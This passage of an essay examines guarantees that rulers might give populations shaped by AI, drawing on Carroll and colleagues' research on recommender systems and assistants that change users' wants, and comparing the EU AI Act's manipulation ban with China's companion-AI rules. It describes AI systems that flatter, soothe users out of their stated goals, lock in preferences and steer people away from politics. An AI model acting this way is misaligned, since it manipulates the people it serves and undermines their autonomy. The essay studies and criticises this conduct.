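Rulers who promise to give people what they want at each moment are in the same position as the system that adds up Bob's daily scores. They might not realise it, because some ordinary technology already works roughly this way. When a recommendation system learns from clicks, each click reflects the user's wants at that time, even if those wants have changed since the user started using it.

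They could avoid the long-run incentive by looking at only one day at a time. That would protect Bob, because his first day scores −100, but it wouldn't protect anyone from influence that raises the score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a better response today but makes users lose faith in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, and YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. If Ruth's rulers counted only tonight's mood, her companion would change the subject tonight. Shortening the accounting period therefore replaces an incentive to change people's wants slowly with an incentive to use quick tricks.

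A promise that people will be satisfied in the end rewards influence even more, although it sounds wiser because people often understand their own lives better in retrospect. The converted Bob approves of the first day too, so a single day of conspiracy theories now scores +100.

Carroll and colleagues show how this could happen without malice. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she later asks for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers follow a similar rule, which may help explain why they flatter. A government with forty years to shape people's wants before asking whether they were satisfied could do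 much more.

### Wants at signing

The rulers might instead promise to satisfy the wants people have on the day of signing. If Ruth wants a say that day, nothing they do to her later can release them from the promise, and they would be in breach until they gave her one. Rulers who mean to keep all their power would therefore either never sign or shape people's wants before signing.

This wording also ties people to wants they have outgrown. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot then encourages those habits, even if he would have come to question them.

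A guarantee based on people's original wants can push them away from those wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, and he would then hate it. The assistant would keep him writing because he would be a success by his original wants, even though by then he would score each period of his life at −10.

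Rulers could set the guarantee to expire and ask people whether to renew it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, proposes such clauses for major international treaties. They work well when people have changed their minds for their own reasons. But Carroll and colleagues point out that asking people again doesn't necessarily end lock-in, because someone whom the system has changed may ask to stay as he is, as Ruth might after twenty years of the show.

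The wording also doesn't address people born later, such as Mina, the nursery child, who wasn't there to sign. The rulers could treat her as wanting whatever her parents wanted, but it would be strange to owe her that, since children often want something else. After a century, the signatories would be dead, and a promise about their wants would protect nobody.

### Wants without the rulers' influence

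Mina might do better under a promise to give people what they would have wanted without the rulers' influence. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how someone's wants develop with how they would have developed if the AI system had done nothing. They accept that it is hard to say what doing nothing means in practice, even for a chatbot, which people can live without. It would be harder to say for rulers on whom a whole population depends.

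A ruler who runs every school and screen has no such option. Closing the schools would shape children's wants at least as much as keeping them open. He would have to invent a version of Mina who grew up without his influence, and he could invent one who disliked politics.

Some influence is also good for people. A girl who learned to read only because of the state's schools would not have wanted books without them, so this promise wouldn't entitle her to any. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which forbids a system from doing anything that changes how people's wants develop. In most of their examples, that rule allows only inaction.

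A real comparison group would be better than an imaginary Mina. Suppose the rulers let outsiders run the schools and the media for a tenth of the population, chosen at random. If 70% of that group wanted a say in government and 5% of everyone else did, the rulers could hardly claim that the others would have lost interest anyway. The outsiders would influence people too, so the group wouldn't show what people want when nobody shapes their wants, but it would give the promise a baseline that the rulers hadn't made up. The rulers would probably refuse, since a million people would grow up outside their control.

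### What every possible version of a person would accept

The last wording in the table comes from an objective that Carroll and colleagues designed themselves. A policy passes if every version of the person that the system could produce likes it at least as much as inaction. The system then chooses a passing policy that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

This rule never harms anyone by the standards of any of their selves. But in Bob's case it allows no action, because the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, people should ask whether to build the system at all.

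The rule has a worse flaw when applied to a government. Suppose Ruth's rulers relent and want to hold elections. They can condition people as the nurses conditioned Mina, so one possible Ruth finds elections distressing and would rather the rulers did nothing. Her objection blocks the elections, although nobody has ever conditioned Ruth and that version of her doesn't exist. If the rulers could also produce a Ruth who despised comfort, her objection would block the food. The promise therefore requires less of rulers as they get better at changing people.

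### The same numbers, a different story

Suppose the system is a teacher that steers a pupil into chemistry lessons instead of showing Bob conspiracy theories. She hates the first lesson and scores it −100, but she comes to love chemistry and scores every later lesson +100. The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, yet most people would approve of the steering. Carroll and colleagues make this point with other versions of Bob's story, and conclude that the scores alone are sometimes not enough to determine which behaviour is best.

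So a guarantee can't exclude manufactured contentment just by naming the right person and time. Someone also has to decide which changes in people's wants are acceptable, using markers such as openness, reversibility and access to rival sources. The rulers could offer to decide this themselves by promising people what they ought to want. Carroll and colleagues include a version of that objective, and it works well if whoever picks the wants picks good ones, but Mond would willingly make the same promise.

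Wants about one's own wants, such as Ruth's wish not to lose her interest in politics, might help, but their model can't directly represent them. Rulers could promise never to change an adult's wants against her stated wishes. That would protect Ruth as she is now, unless they first got her to withdraw the wish, but it wouldn't help Mina, who never had the chance to state one.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without any theory, to help friends and relatives whose wants change. That is true, but a person who gets bad help from a friend can stop listening to him and turn to someone else.

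### Promising goods and conditions

Rulers could promise goods and conditions instead of satisfaction. A warm flat stays warm whatever Ruth's companion tells her, so changing what she wants would not help the rulers keep this promise.

The easiest part of the guarantee to write is a floor of basics such as housing, medicine, food, safety and education, which covers much of Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Once AI had made goods cheap, a fixed basket of these would cost the rulers almost nothing, but it might look miserable in fifty years. The guarantee could instead promise a share of output. If the economy produced $100,000 a person, 1% of output would give everyone $1,000 now and more as the economy grew.

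A welfare floor still lets rulers shape what people want. They could keep clinics open but teach people that only weaklings see a doctor, and hardly anybody would go. So rulers would also have to promise not to appoint, license, dismiss, or fund at their discretion the people who run some of the schools and news services, which shape people's wants.

Access to independent sources isn't enough, since nearly half of the Beijing students who got free access without encouragement never used it. So children should also hear rival views in class, from teachers who disagree with each other.

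The third part is human company. Rulers can't promise anybody a friend, but they can promise not to replace teachers and carers with machines against people's wishes, to let families live near each other, and to let people meet without a companion listening. Company is probably good in itself, and it also gives people wants that the rulers didn't design. For that reason, rulers would like the promise of unobserved meetings least.

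These promises conflict with a promise of satisfaction. Suppose the independent schools are good, and half their pupils grow up wanting a vote that the rulers won't give them. Satisfaction falls because the rulers kept their promise about schools. If they had also promised that everyone would be satisfied, they could keep that promise only by breaking the one about schools. It would be better for the guarantee to state that satisfaction surveys don't count as proof that the rulers have kept it.

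### Who could check

| Promise | What a checker could look at | Who could do it | How rulers might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Surveys | Independent researchers, with great difficulty | Change the wants, or frighten people into good answers |
| A floor of goods | Death rates, medical tests, flats, how many people use the clinic | Visiting doctors and inspectors | Show visitors the best towns |
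| Independent schools and media | Who appoints and pays the staff, and whether a critical story gets published | Foreign journalists and teachers | Own the independent services secretly |
| Human company | Class sizes, numbers of carers, diaries of how people spend their time | Researchers, and people themselves | Put listening devices in the meeting places |

A visiting doctor can measure blood pressure without relying on anybody's opinion of the government. She should choose which towns to visit and return unannounced. A journalist could test the ten news services by offering each a true story about a closed clinic. If they all turn it down, they probably have the same owner, despite their different names.

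Even in a thoroughly conditioned population, most people could report some of this accurately. Ruth knows whether she saw her sister last week and whether a person or a machine teaches her nephew.

None of these inspectors can make the rulers do anything. They can publish a report, but the people it concerns can't vote, strike or leave. Foreign governments might care, or a rival within the ruling group might use the report. Otherwise the rulers can throw the inspectors out, and the main consequence is that everyone will guess why. Pettit's point about the doorkeeper applies here, because a guarantee that rulers can cancel whenever they like only describes what they currently choose to do.

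The parts of the guarantee that best rule out manufactured contentment would also return some power to the population, because people with independent newspapers, rival teachers and private meetings can organise. Rulers who insist on keeping all power can honestly promise the welfare floor, but they have strong reasons to break the rest of the guarantee.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act already bans some AI manipulation. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that the system must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit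 people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that a year after the bans took effect, nobody had announced an enforcement action. It also describes enforcement power as scattered among many national authorities.

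The law covers governments. The non-binding guidelines treat public authorities that build or use AI systems like companies. If a ministry ran Ruth's companion, the ban would apply to it.

The Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The European Court of Justice defines national security to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's political or social structures, and Ruth's rulers might say that an interest in elections does that. But her companion also chats about her sister's baby, so it doesn't serve only national security. Under the guidelines, the Act still covers systems with mixed purposes, though security agencies may use them for national security. So the ministry couldn't legally have the companion steer her away from politics, but a security agency with a national security reason perhaps could.

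The requirement of significant harm is a bigger gap. If Ruth loves her evenings and has a good doctor, a regulator would have to explain how her companion harmed her. On hedonism and simple versions of desire-satisfaction theory, it may not have. Mina is even harder to protect under this wording, because a baby makes no informed decisions about politics that could be impaired. The ban also applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't cover human nurses or printed textbooks. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the guidelines also exclude lawful persuasion from the ban. Daniel's tutor might be defended as lawful persuasion, since it never says anything false.

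Finally, each member state designates its own authorities to enforce the ban. This is reasonable while those states have courts, elections and a free press, and while the European Court can overrule them. In a country like Ruth's, the regulator would work for the same rulers who were doing the manipulating.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five state bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the December 2025 draft a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, from an early focus on controlling content to a broader range of harms to society.

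The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of talking and offer the public sustained emotional interaction. Providers may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their rights. They also may not make replacing social contact or controlling users' psychology a goal of the service.

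Under the rules, the service must remind people to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, and it must stop promptly if a user asks to leave. Providers may not offer children virtual relatives or partners, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other services of this type.

As written, these rules describe Ruth's companion better than the European ban does, because they explicitly mention dependence, damaged relationships and control of people's psychology. They also address the attachment that Kirk and colleagues found in their experiment. The reminders might not help much, judging by the study of warning labels on flattering chatbots.

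But the same Measures bar providers from generating content that incites people to subvert state power or goes against core socialist values, and they require training data to fit those values too. A provider would face legal risk if its companion spoke warmly about competitive elections, but probably not if the companion changed the subject. In City-Yuwa's translation, providers must also produce calming content when a user shows extreme mood swings. That is sensible when the user is in despair, but calming someone who is furious about a closed clinic is roughly what Ruth's companion does.

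Tutoring services are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction, so Daniel's tutor might fall outside the rules. The state also encourages providers to expand into culture, childcare and company for old people. Even if every provider followed the rules, many children and pensioners could still spend their days with companions that all avoid the same subjects.

State bodies review the providers' safety reports, inspect the providers and punish violations. Fines for refusing to correct a violation run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health is harmed, but the power to shut down a service matters more. The Measures don't provide for anyone to inspect the state bodies. So the Measures may well protect people from companies that want their attention, but they don't protect people from a government that wants them to lose interest in politics.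 They would help such a government a little by keeping rival views out of the companions.

### Ranking the outcomes

Suppose no guarantee gives people any power, and their rulers will either neglect them, manufacture their contentment, or provide for them without changing their wants. Manufactured contentment seems to fit the category of unrecoverable dystopia, which the philosopher Toby Ord counts in *The Precipice* (2020) as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. Civilisation survives in such a dystopia, but in a form with "little or no value".

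According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, Ord distinguishes these dystopias by how many inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, but its inhabitants can't coordinate to end it. Some people want an enforced dystopia and impose it on the rest, as in *1984*. Most people in a desired dystopia want it. The entry's example of a desired dystopia is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined brilliant civilisation of machines that aren't conscious. They might insist that their lives are worth living, but there would be nobody whose life could go well or badly.

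Manufactured contentment resembles this, since most people in it would want it to continue. But Ruth and Mina are conscious and enjoy most of their days, which is a very large difference. The EA Forum entry points out that whether a civilisation is a dystopia can depend on one's moral theory. A utilitarian might even apply the word to a world where everybody lived for ever like today's luckiest people, if a far happier one had been possible. So a society can lack most of the value it could have had and still be much better than starvation.

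Forethought argues that the future need not be either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. If those were the only possibilities, people who care about the long term could concentrate entirely on avoiding catastrophe. But if one person became permanent dictator of the world, society could be almost anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what he wanted. He might learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out so that he wouldn't have to change his plans.

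Forethought gives an example in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0 but make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a future without the government is worth 100 provided extinction is avoided, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. A rule that counted only catastrophes would favor the government, which is the worse option.

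The same reasoning applies to rulers and their subjects. Suppose there is a 10% chance of neglect, worth 0, and a 90% chance of manufactured contentment, worth 40. Campaigners who cut the risk of neglect to 5% would gain 0.05 × 40 = 2. If they instead got independent schools into the guarantee, raising the value of the better outcome to 50, they would gain 0.9 × 10 = 9. These figures are invented, and with others, cutting the risk would gain more. But if manufactured contentment were worth nothing, it wouldn't matter whether the rulers fed people or let them starve, which is very hard to believe.

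Neglect therefore comes last, because hunger and untreated disease are bad on every theory of well-being discussed here. Neglected people's desire for something better would be a good reason to rank neglect higher if they could act on it, since a contented population will never ask for change. But if they are powerless, their discontent mostly makes them miserable, and many of them will die. Rulers who shape wants instead of providing for people are only a little better than neglectful ones, because people who have learned not to mind bad medicine still die early.

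The choice between full provision with and without shaped wants is harder. A hedonist will favour conditioning if it removes only Ruth's miserable hour a day and leaves her pleasures alone, since across ten million people like her that would remove ten million miserable hours a day. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss even permanent engineered bliss out of hand. But in his book, bliss is a fallback for people who could do almost anything they liked, and nobody else picks it for them.

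Providing for people without reshaping their wants still seems better. On an objective-list theory, the unhappy Ruth keeps things that the conditioned Ruth loses, such as an accurate view of her situation and justified anger about it. Her anger is also useful, because if the rulers' systems close her clinic by mistake, she will complain, and rulers who care about her need to hear that complaint. Rulers who leave Ruth alone can still offer her conditioning later, but they may never be able to give Mina an interest in politics that she had no chance to form. Someone who gives hedonism a 60% chance of being right should still hesitate before denying every future generation that chance.

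A ruler who worries about Ruth's miserable hour has other ways to help. He could offer adults the temporary version of Tom's course, with no penalty for refusing, and keep it out of the nurseries. Some people would take it and be glad. It would reduce the misery without changing anyone who wanted to stay angry.
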